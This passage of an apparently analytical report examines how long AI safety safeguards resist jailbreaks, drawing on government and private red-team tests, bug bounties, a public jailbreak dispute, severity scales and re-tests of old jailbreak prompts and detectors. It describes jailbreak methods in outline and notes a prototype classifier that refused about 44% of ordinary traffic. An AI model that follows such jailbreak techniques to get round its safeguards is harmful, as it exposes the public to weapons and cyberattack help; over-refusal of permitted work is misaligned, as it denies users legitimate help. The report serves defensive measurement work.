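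Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI states that it mitigated all of their findings before launch. It does not report how many findings there were or how many hours the testers spent, and the hours can't be inferred from the length of the testing period.

### Claude Fable 5 and the models of September

Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 that it expects its cyber classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though not to be perfect. Researchers can test this target by measuring how long experts must work to defeat the classifiers.

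AISI was still testing the final safeguards when Anthropic released the model in June. Within a few hours, its team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cyber work. After about two more days, the team had extended the jailbreak to agentic tasks and could sometimes get the model through several malicious steps, but could not yet get it to complete long tasks reliably.

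Whether the safeguards met Anthropic's target depends on what counts as a break. If a useful answer to a single question counts, they fell short. If a break requires reliable help with a complete attack, testers had not broken them by the end of the interim report, so the time to break is censored, known only to exceed roughly two or three days. AISI warned against comparing these times with its results for other models, because the testing window was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

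Private testers mostly attacked Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, fitted with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The security firm Trajectory Labs had a method that could get the model to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. It had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and took five days to adapt it to the launch version. The firm spent roughly five more days on an automated attack technique and found no universal jailbreak. Another firm, 10a Labs, tried for about 20 hours to get help with ransomware and failed.

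The five days of adaptation measure how long an update delays an attacker who already has a working method. A developer that changed its safeguards every four days could, in principle, keep such an attacker from ever catching up. However, this result comes from one team working on one task, and an attacker who learned from each change would probably adapt faster the next time.

Anthropic picked tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so when testers failed, the safeguards were a more likely reason than the model's inability to do the task.

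By September the published results looked better for the defenders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the new model and sent more than 6,500 requests. The testers found no universal jailbreak and obtained no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. They reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic reviewed these and concluded that the model had given help that its policy allows. In four cases the testers obtained a working attack, but only after a weaker model had supplied critical steps.

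Those four cases can count as successes or failures, depending on the question. Anthropic asks whether its safeguards let through anything forbidden, and they did not. An official worried about attacks might ask whether using the model left the attacker better off, which is less clear. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well unaided, but the testers would have had to repeat the tasks without Fable 5.1 to show it.

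Going 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak also rules out only average search times below about 25 hours, at 95% confidence and for this team and its methods. If the chance of success per hour is constant and the average search takes 25 hours, a team would still go 74 hours without success 5% of the time. To rule out averages below 100 hours, the team would need about 300 hours without success.

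OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's, covers the first OpenAI model to reach the company's highest threshold for cyber capability. Four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock behaviour that the policy blocks. OpenAI then checked how much the jailbreak reduced the model's ability to do the work. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attack code, and the company added mitigations for them.

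OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU hours for one part of this automated testing, less than a third of the figure for GPT-5.6. The two figures are not a reliable comparison of effort, because the new one leaves out the computing used by the attacking models and OpenAI says its attackers have become more efficient. The card's account of jailbreak testing includes no safeguard test by AISI, so Astra has no result to compare with the six hours for GPT-5.5 or the repeated breaks of GPT-5.6. It is encouraging that private teams found nothing, but a failed attempt by AISI, which broke the last two models, would be much stronger evidence.

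### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard avoids some of these problems by subjecting every model to the same attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the researchers took known jailbreaks apart and built a toolkit that recombines the parts automatically. They sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. A jailbreak had to pass the 75% threshold described earlier. The price of a jailbreak is what an attacker with the same toolkit would expect to spend to find one.

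For a random search, the reasoning is simple:

*expected cost = cost of trying one attack ÷ share of attacks that work*

If each attempt costs $2 and one in 50 works, an attacker should expect to spend $100 to succeed. After 300 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as 1%, so at $2 an attempt, testers can conclude only that the expected cost is at least $200. A larger search that also found nothing would raise that minimum, even though the model was no harder to attack.

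xAI's Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break: the $58 attack worked in every domain tested, and one for cyber requests alone cost $24. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, withstood every attack, which put their price above an estimated $14,000. The researchers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a patch that blocked one reported jailbreak would have left an attacker with plenty of others. Some of the parts came from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes.

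The $14,000 figure is a lower bound only for attackers who use this toolkit, and other methods may be cheaper. At an assumed fee of $200 an hour, an expert who needed ten hours would cost $2,000. AISI often needed only hours to jailbreak GPT-5.6, though it had special access and did its testing before OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks it reported. The two results are compatible because GPT-5.6 Sol resisted recombinations of popular techniques, while people who could invent new techniques and watch how the safeguards reacted still got through.

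FAR.AI acknowledges that its prices assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. If the success rate were ten times higher, the expected cost under the formula would fall to a tenth.

The price also doesn't show how serious a universal jailbreak is. A $58 jailbreak that yields textbook material may be less dangerous than a $20,000 one that yields a working attack on a bank. AISI gives a similar warning about its forty-fold comparison, noting that a model can comply with a harmful request and still give an answer that is wrong or that a novice could not use. Anthropic's severity scale, described earlier, measures how much a jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has, and OpenAI checks whether a jailbroken model can still do the work.

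This is a good reason not to read the leaderboard as a ranking of danger, but it does less to excuse the weaker models. Every weakness FAR.AI found was to a known class of attack that other developers already defended against, so the low prices show that two companies had left out available protections. FAR.AI has proposed those defences as a minimum standard. It has also kept some of its attacks secret, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare for the test without improving its safeguards more generally.

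### Comparing one test with another

The published results use such different definitions of success that their times do not form a series.

| Test | What the attacker had to achieve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, two unnamed models | High compliance with biological misuse requests | 10 minutes; over 7 hours |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | Forbidden content on malicious cyber requests supplied by OpenAI | 6 hours, with success on all of them |
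| AISI, GPT-5.6 | A universal cyber jailbreak | Found in every round, often within hours |
| AISI, Claude Fable 5 | Answers to single cyber questions | A few hours |
| AISI, Claude Fable 5 | Reliable completion of long cyber tasks | Not achieved after about two more days |
| Trajectory Labs, Claude Fable 5.1 | A working attack from the model alone | Not achieved in about 74 hours |
| FAR.AI, four models | Success on over 75% of requests in a domain | $58 to more than $14,000 |

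The times recorded in these tests rose from 10 minutes in the first AISI test to more than 74 hours in September 2026. The domain, the tester and the definition of success also changed between tests, so the increase doesn't show that safeguards became hundreds of times stronger. It is safer to conclude that the public attacks that once took minutes no longer work on well-defended models, while experts who can invent new attacks have often still needed only hours or days.

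Attackers also improve, so a steady time to break may conceal progress on both sides. Davies said that whenever defenders had made progress over the previous two years, AISI's team had developed more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced a technique that automates part of the search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI notes that many of its private testers build knowledge from one launch to the next. If a team becomes twice as productive and still needs six hours, the safeguard has become about twice as hard to break, even though the published time hasn't changed.

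One remedy is to keep the attacker fixed. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 with an automated attacker based on one of its own models, which could send the target up to 400 turns and go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker got Claude Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short cyber tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. Because the same attacker was used each time, improvements in attacker skill cannot explain the difference.

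However, safeguards may do well against a fixed attacker because they were trained on its attacks. Anthropic had also trained Fable 5's classifiers on attacks from its automated red-teamers, which may partly explain the 5%. A human team could avoid this problem by attacking an older model again each time it tests a new one. If the old model now takes two hours instead of six, the team has become about three times as fast and can adjust the new model's time accordingly. The team would have to find a new jailbreak for the old model, since reusing the first one would take only minutes.

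Special access also makes expert testers' times shorter than a lone criminal's would be. A tester who can see why a classifier blocked a request will usually find a way past it sooner than an outsider who sees only a refusal, and a developer is unlikely to ban an invited tester's account. On the other hand, testers work in small teams for a few days or weeks, while outsiders can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale and can share what they learn. Nobody has published a test in which equally skilled teams attacked the same safeguards with and without the extra access, so there is no sound basis for multiplying AISI's hours by any fixed number to estimate an outsider's time.

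The choice of models may cause the largest bias. The named models with published expert hours come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which invited the testers and published the results. Those two companies also made the two models that FAR.AI could not break. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best available measurement is a price of less than $300, and no expert hours are available. Anyone who relied on the published hours alone would overestimate how well companies protect their leading models.

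## Bounties and public claims after launch

Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can attack its safeguards, and some people do it for prize money or attention. This brings in far more attackers than a developer could invite to a private test, and they attack during the period when a break exposes the public. But the published results are selective, because companies decide which bounty results to release and people who post jailbreaks on social media decide what to show.

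### Anthropic's classifier bounty

Anthropic has published the fullest bounty results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a programme run with HackerOne, which manages bug bounties. The target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fitted with prototype safety classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could win up to $15,000 for a single method that got the model to answer all of them. An answer counted if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of a typical answer from an unprotected model.

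Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated over two months. They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Anthropic still paid $95,000 because awards rose with the number of questions answered.

The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with participants' own reports of their hours, which may make it too high. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the total only as more than 3,000 hours, which is near the bottom of that range. On the central estimate, the 183 active participants spent an average of about 26 hours each. The bounty was a good test against people who will spend a few days on a safeguard, but a weaker one against someone who needs 100 hours to learn how the classifiers behave, because many people's shorter attempts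 don't replicate one person's sustained effort.

The prototype was also too strict to sell, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A safeguard that refuses that much should be hard to get past. The bounty showed that strong protection was possible, but Anthropic still had to achieve it in a usable product.

### A week open to the public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a classifier-protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

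If the demonstration had lasted five days, the published result would have been that nobody broke the system. The two-month bounty also ended on a fixed date, so its result of "no universal jailbreak" is a censored observation.

Anthropic offered no prize at first. On 5 February it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The first full success came about three days later. The prize may have sped this up by attracting better attackers or keeping them working, or the timing may be a coincidence. If the prize did matter, the five days depended partly on how much Anthropic was paying.

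Anthropic points out that breaking the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them on a commercial model as attacks came in. Because everyone attacked the same classifiers, the result is more useful as a measure of time to break.

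### Four later designs

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports the results of similar bounties that Anthropic ran on four later classifier systems. The paper calls a break high-risk if one attack gets at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer on more than five of eight questions. A universal jailbreak has to do this on all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Published discovery time |
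|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the high-risk breaks |
| Final production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the high-risk break |

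The discovery times for the first two systems are for universal jailbreaks, and those for the other two are for lesser breaks, so the rise to 100 hours and the sharp drop after it don't form a single trend.

They also cover only the successes. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk break, which took 30 hours to discover. Someone could report this as a break in 30 hours or as one break per 1,736 hours. The 30 hours are closer to what a talented attacker needs, while the larger figure includes the work of everyone who failed. Participants found no universal jailbreaks in those 1,736 hours. If the chance of finding one is the same in every hour of work, this result rules out, at 95% confidence, an average of less than about 580 hours for this crowd to find one.

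Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system is the most robust of the four, because it had the fewest high-risk breaks per attempt. But it had one break in 198,000 attempts, which is weak evidence for ranking it first. A system only as strong as the third would have one break or none in that many attempts nearly half the time, and one as weak as the oldest design would do so about 12% of the time. The practical gains are much clearer. The final system refuses 0.05% of production traffic and uses about 3.5% as much compute as the oldest design.

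Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the third system without finding a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. That footnote may be the most useful result for anyone measuring lags, because without it an outsider would have recorded the system as unbroken.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

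OpenAI has run bounties for universal biology jailbreaks since July 2025, when *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened for ChatGPT agent. Two months later, *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several jailbreaks. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* kept the top prize but reduced the number of questions to five. It opened for applications on 23 April 2026, the day OpenAI published the model's system card. In July, *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

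OpenAI has published the rules, prizes and dates of these programmes, but it does not appear to have published how many people took part, how long they worked or whether anyone won. OpenAI said in the GPT-5.5 system card that the bounty would show whether a reproducible universal jailbreak existed after deployment, so that the company could fix it quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on the same day as the new bounty terms. Its account of safeguard testing covers AISI and four private organisations but gives no bounty results.

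OpenAI raised the GPT-5.5 reward with 18 days of testing left, which weakly suggests that nobody had won the original $25,000. That reward was for the first universal jailbreak only, so raising it would make little sense if someone had already won. But the new terms no longer restrict the reward to the first finder, so OpenAI may have had a winner and been willing to pay again.

Even complete bounty results for GPT-5 would not show how long after launch its safeguards were first broken. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, and bounty testing began 40 days later, on 16 September. An attacker could have found a jailbreak in August, and OpenAI could have fixed it before testing began. The bounty measures how long the September version withstood invited participants.

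The size of the prize also limits what an unclaimed bounty can show. An expert who charges $200 an hour and is certain to win $25,000 would break even at 125 hours of work, but with a one-in-five chance of winning, the break-even point drops to 25 hours. The prize could therefore go unclaimed even if an expert could break the safeguard in a month of full-time work. Some people take part for other reasons, such as curiosity or reputation, but the confidentiality terms make it harder to gain a reputation this way.

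### What participants may disclose

OpenAI's bounty terms for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 state that "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement). Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from Anthropic's bounty for biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, which forbid participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. Anthropic chose to publish the hours and success rates from its classifier bounties, but a participant who disagreed with the company's account would need its permission to say so publicly.

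Some secrecy is justified because criminals can copy a jailbreak posted before the developer has fixed it. But a record of time to break needs only the date, the model and some measure of severity, none of which gives an attacker instructions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, with exceptions for warning governments and other developers. Under the current terms, someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models might not be allowed to tell the other companies.

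These terms may also change who takes part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite online reactions to the GPT-5.5 bounty in which potential participants objected to signing. If the most skilled people stay away, a bounty will make the safeguard look stronger than it is, and the developer may never learn what they could have found.

Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has looser terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other developers, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. However, the channel pays nothing, so attackers have less reason to search for jailbreaks.

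Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes or have no such programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. That jailbreak would not have appeared in any public bounty record. If a company has no working channel for reports, a lack of reported jailbreaks is weak evidence that its safeguards work.

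### Claims made in public

People can also post their results publicly instead of reporting them through a company's channel. Few of these claims come with a clear date, evidence and a reply from the developer. The table compares two of them with Anthropic's public demonstration, whose results the company checked and announced itself. The security news site SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken GPT-5.

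| System | Launch | Date of claim | What the claimants showed | Who checked | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers | 3 February 2025 | Sixth and seventh days | Four participants got answers to all eight questions | Anthropic | Accepted one jailbreak as universal and paid all four people |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | After launch | At least three groups said they had jailbroken it | No independent check known | Told SC Media that testing had included about 5,000 hours of red-teaming |
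| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | Screenshots of answers on several sensitive topics | Anthropic | Denied that the safety systems had failed |

Public claims tend to make safeguards look as if they break quickly. A jailbreak on launch day attracts more interest than one found six months later, and hardly anyone posts about failed attempts. The first claim also comes from the fastest of many attackers, so it tends to come sooner when more people try. If 100 people attack a model independently, and each would need 50 days on average with a constant chance of success over time, the first success comes after half a day on average. With only ten people, it takes five days against the same safeguard. Attackers can therefore break a popular model sooner than an obscure one with weaker protection.

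The 5,000 hours of testing on GPT-5 do not refute the claims against it. The UK AI Security Institute's results showed that a model can resist experts for hours in a heavily defended domain and fail within minutes elsewhere. Settling the question would require knowing which requests the claimants used and how useful the answers were.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5 through prompting, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Pliny, who has a reputation for jailbreaking new models, said the method had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny's evidence was screenshots and what they said was the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model.

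Anthropic replied that the post did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems. On its account, Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, which is a known weakness of nearly all language models. Fable 5's main protection against the worst misuse comes from separate classifiers, and persuading the model to continue does not disable them. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The company also reviewed recent use more widely and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

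One possible explanation for the answers that did not come from Fable 5 is that it passes sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An outsider who received such an answer might reasonably believe it came from Fable 5. The system prompt matters less, because Anthropic publishes such prompts itself and does not treat their disclosure as a security failure.

Neither side gave outsiders enough evidence to settle the dispute. Pliny chose which screenshots to post, and Anthropic's review relied on usage records that only it could see. Pliny's claim could well be accurate if it means the model gave answers it was trained to refuse, and Anthropic's reply could also be accurate because it was defending the classifiers. But refusal training is also a safeguard, and a developer that counts it as a layer of protection before launch should count its failure afterwards.

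Two days later, when the government acted on a separate report from Amazon, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* took a similar position but predicted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

### How serious a jailbreak has to be

Anthropic designed the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, described earlier, to make such arguments easier to settle. Its five levels are 0 (none, or informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak receives a score on each of four axes, and the sum determines its provisional level.

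| Axis | Question | What moves the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Higher if it speeds up experts, lower if an expert has to sort good output from bad |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | Zero if it works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort separates the method from a working attack? | Higher if the model does more of the work |
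| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the method? | Full score if it is public, zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated level 0, regardless of the other axes. Pliny's cyber examples would be level 0 if Anthropic was right that they contained only public information. Graders can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, is more dangerous in combination with another, or produces a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, such as one revealing a new critical flaw in widely used software.

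As the Log4Shell example showed, the capability score for a behaviour can fall to zero once ordinary tools can do the same thing. A grade can also rise when the behaviour becomes easier to discover. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in March and reports it privately. Its grade rises if someone posts it in May, then drops to zero if free tools can do the same work by December, even if the developer never changes the model. A database that stored only the latest grade would lose the record of the months when the jailbreak was dangerous.

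The severity cutoff largely determines a model's time to break. Suppose attackers reach level 1 on the first day after launch and level 2 on day 12, and have not reached level 3 when observation ends on day 90. A critic can quote one day and the developer "more than 90 days" for the same safeguards.

Fable 5's time to break is one day if Pliny's answers count. If only a universal jailbreak counts, Anthropic knew of no break by the end of June, but the safeguards had faced only about three days of public attack because of the suspension. The 18 days of suspension up to 30 June provide almost no evidence of the safeguards' strength.

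Anthropic's own bounty shows the same effect. None of its 113 reports contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, but nine contained substantial answers to more than six. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five. When half the detail was enough, four reports succeeded on even the most resistant question. In the public demonstration, 339 users passed the first question and only four passed the last.

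The programmer Simon Willison objected to the strict cutoff at the time, saying that a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend the cutoff by arguing that a novice can't tell good instructions from bad, and so would need reliable, detailed answers at nearly every step. That is a fair argument about novices and weapons, but it is less persuasive for an expert who lacks one piece of information.

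The case is more mixed for cyberattacks. OpenAI argues that serious misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each turn will lose time and get worse results. But one newly discovered flaw can be valuable even if the jailbreak that produced it never works again, which is why the severity scale lets graders raise the level for a single output. The most useful record would give the date attackers first reached each level, so readers could choose a cutoff suited to the harm they have in mind.

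### Developers as their own graders

Someone still has to assign scores on the scale, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers score jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules that outsiders can't see, even though a high score damages the developer's reputation. This is a real conflict of interest, though both writers also have an interest here, since Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper has had a report ignored.

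A bounty's result can depend heavily on what the grader counts as a break. In Anthropic's ten-question bounty, one report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content, but an error in the surrounding software then let a short stretch of text through. They disclosed this and did not count it as a break of the classifiers, which is reasonable in a paper about classifiers. A measure of exposure should count it, however, because the attacker gets the answer whichever component fails.

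Automatic grading caused less trouble in the public demonstration. The grader, itself a Claude model, refused to assess about 1% of submissions. Anthropic estimated that rerunning it with corrections would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of them. The most important decision was Anthropic's own judgement that only one of the four full successes was universal.

Under the severity scale, a developer may not lower a provisional level, but it still chooses the scores behind that level. Capability gain leaves the most room for argument because scoring it means judging what attackers could do without the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers appeal to an independent expert, who would apply a published set of rules. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include each such case in published statistics.

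## Re-testing old jailbreaks on newer models

Bounties and public claims record when someone first breaks a safeguard, but rarely whether the jailbreak keeps working. Researchers can find out by saving the attack and running it again on later versions of the model. This is the easiest way to estimate persistence because it requires neither the developer's help nor new attack ideas. The longest records date from 2023 and early 2024 and cover models far weaker than today's, so their percentages are out of date, but they are still useful for working out what a persistence figure measures.

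### What the 240 days measure

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Their most quoted finding is that one highly effective prompt had "persisted online for over 240 days". That figure measures how long the prompt circulated, which can differ from how long it worked, because a prompt can stay online long after it has stopped working and people can lose interest in one that still works.

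In a separate experiment, the researchers tested how long the prompts stayed effective. They tried 55 prompts from the 11 largest families on three date-stamped versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They combined each prompt with 390 forbidden questions and asked each question five times.

| GPT-3.5 version | Success with no jailbreak | Average success of the 55 prompts | Success of the best prompt |
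|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

On the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts (about 71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time, but three families of prompts were still circulating in December.

By November, the average shared prompt worked less often than simply asking the question. This is partly because the question set included topics such as political lobbying and legal advice, which the model often answered without any jailbreak. But the November version also refused to do simple sums when the request included one of the failed prompts, so OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. Light rewording raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Three less popular prompts, from a further sample of 129, still worked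 more than 80% of the time.

These results put the median life of a shared prompt between 104 and 250 days, counting from the March version. The average success rate in June was 67%, so fewer than half of the prompts could have been below 10% then, but by November 71% were. Three versions are too few to narrow the range further.

For many users, the lag may have been longer than 250 days. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024; later renamed *JailbreakRadar*) tested a range of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. Until 16 February 2024, software that requested GPT-3.5 from OpenAI without specifying a version still got the June 2023 version. The November version, which defeated most shared prompts, had been out for 102 days by then.

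When OpenAI switched the default to a January 2024 version, success rates fell for every attack but one. Most of the human-written prompts stopped working, while three automated methods that search for new prompts remained fairly effective. If the 55 shared prompts behaved like the few human-written ones in the fortnightly tests, they worked for a median of about 352 days for anyone using the default.

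Success rates on GPT-4 were steadier, with only small declines for two attacks. GPT-4's default was the same June 2023 version throughout the tests, so these results don't show whether jailbreaks are more likely to keep working after a major update on a stronger model.

### Updates that make a model easier to break

A newer version can also be weaker than the one it replaces. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and successive generations of two open-weight families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They used three automated attacks that adapt to each target. The most resistant version of GPT-3.5 was from November 2023, and the January 2024 version was weaker. GPT-4's January 2024 version resisted all three attacks better than its April version. GPT-4o and the smallest Qwen model improved, but the smallest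 Llama 3 model did worse than its Llama 2 predecessor. The study also includes weekly tests, but these measured whether altered text made the models misclassify it and did not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was the hardest of the three to jailbreak but the worst at ordinary classification tasks, which may explain the later slip. On a standard test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, it scored 19%, against 87% and 74% for the other two versions, and it often ignored the required answer format. Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety measures caused the poor performance. If they are right, OpenAI had a commercial reason to loosen those measures, and some old jailbreaks may have started working again as a side effect. OpenAI has not said whether this happened.

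Over longer periods the trend looks better. *JailMeter* (2026) re-ran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, counting only concrete and complete answers as successes, and found that the methods generally succeeded less often on newer models. It also found that small models sometimes seem safer than large ones because they can't follow a complicated attack well enough to give a harmful answer. A low success rate on an old or small model may therefore have little to do with its safeguards.

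The latest models show the same unevenness. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), two families of attack succeeded in 5.76% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. An attempt counted as successful if at least four of five judges ruled the answer harmful. This is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak, which Trajectory Labs failed to find in 74 hours of work on Fable 5.1, so the two results don't conflict. A researcher who tested only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 would have missed the improvement in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found a similar problem when measuring the security of code that models write. Comparing only the first and newest versions from three Chinese developers would have shown progress but hidden a setback in the middle.

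An old jailbreak may also stop working by chance when a developer trains a new model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) studied small models trained separately on the same kind of data, and found that a jailbreak that worked on one might fail on another. The developer may never have known about the jailbreak, and it could work again on the next model.

### How detectors age

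Safeguards can also weaken while the model stays the same, because attackers move on to new jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this for detectors, which are safety classifiers that try to recognise a jailbreak from the user's request alone. The dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests, all from February to December 2023.

A detector trained on the first month of data and never retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers compared it with a detector that they retrained every week, using its own predictions as labels, so nobody had to label data after the first month.

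| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 95.8% | 42 |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% | 3 |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.7% | 3 |

These figures are averages over the whole test period, with each detector set to wrongly flag one in 1,000 ordinary requests. In the final month, the fixed detector caught 94.5% and the self-trained one still caught 99.7%. Retraining once a month did just as well.

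Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so last week's detector could still label most of this week's attacks correctly. It also needed enough labelled data at the start. When the researchers labelled only the first week and retrained every two months, the detector caught 95.5% of jailbreaks at a looser setting, the same as a detector they never retrained.

Self-training did not help against unfamiliar kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tried two types of automated attack that were absent from the dataset, and the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A second system, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also unlocks other harmful answers, caught 51% and 79%. It did worse on familiar jailbreaks, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts. The delay for a new kind of attack therefore depends mainly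 on how soon somebody notices it.

A developer would probably face faster decay than the study measured. The researchers sampled about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 prompts according to votes on a jailbreak-sharing website, so the drift partly reflects their assumptions about which prompts people would choose. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector, but a real attacker can try variations until one gets through.

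Developers have begun to handle this decay through routine maintenance. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small classifier in commercial use that went through six rounds of updates. A separate system monitors live traffic and starts a new round when it confirms an unfamiliar jailbreak or a type of harm that the classifier doesn't cover. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm that goes off when incoming attacks have changed enough for a detector to need recalibration. Such an alarm would let a developer retrain when attacks change instead of on a fixed schedule.

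### One jailbreak on 23 models

The broadest recent re-test, in 2026, ran a single universal jailbreak from September 2025 on 23 models from seven developers. The jailbreak's finder used 179 forbidden requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and cyberattacks. An answer counted as a success only if an automated judge gave it a perfect score for being specific and helpful. Most models were tested twice, once with step-by-step reasoning on and once with it off or at its minimum.

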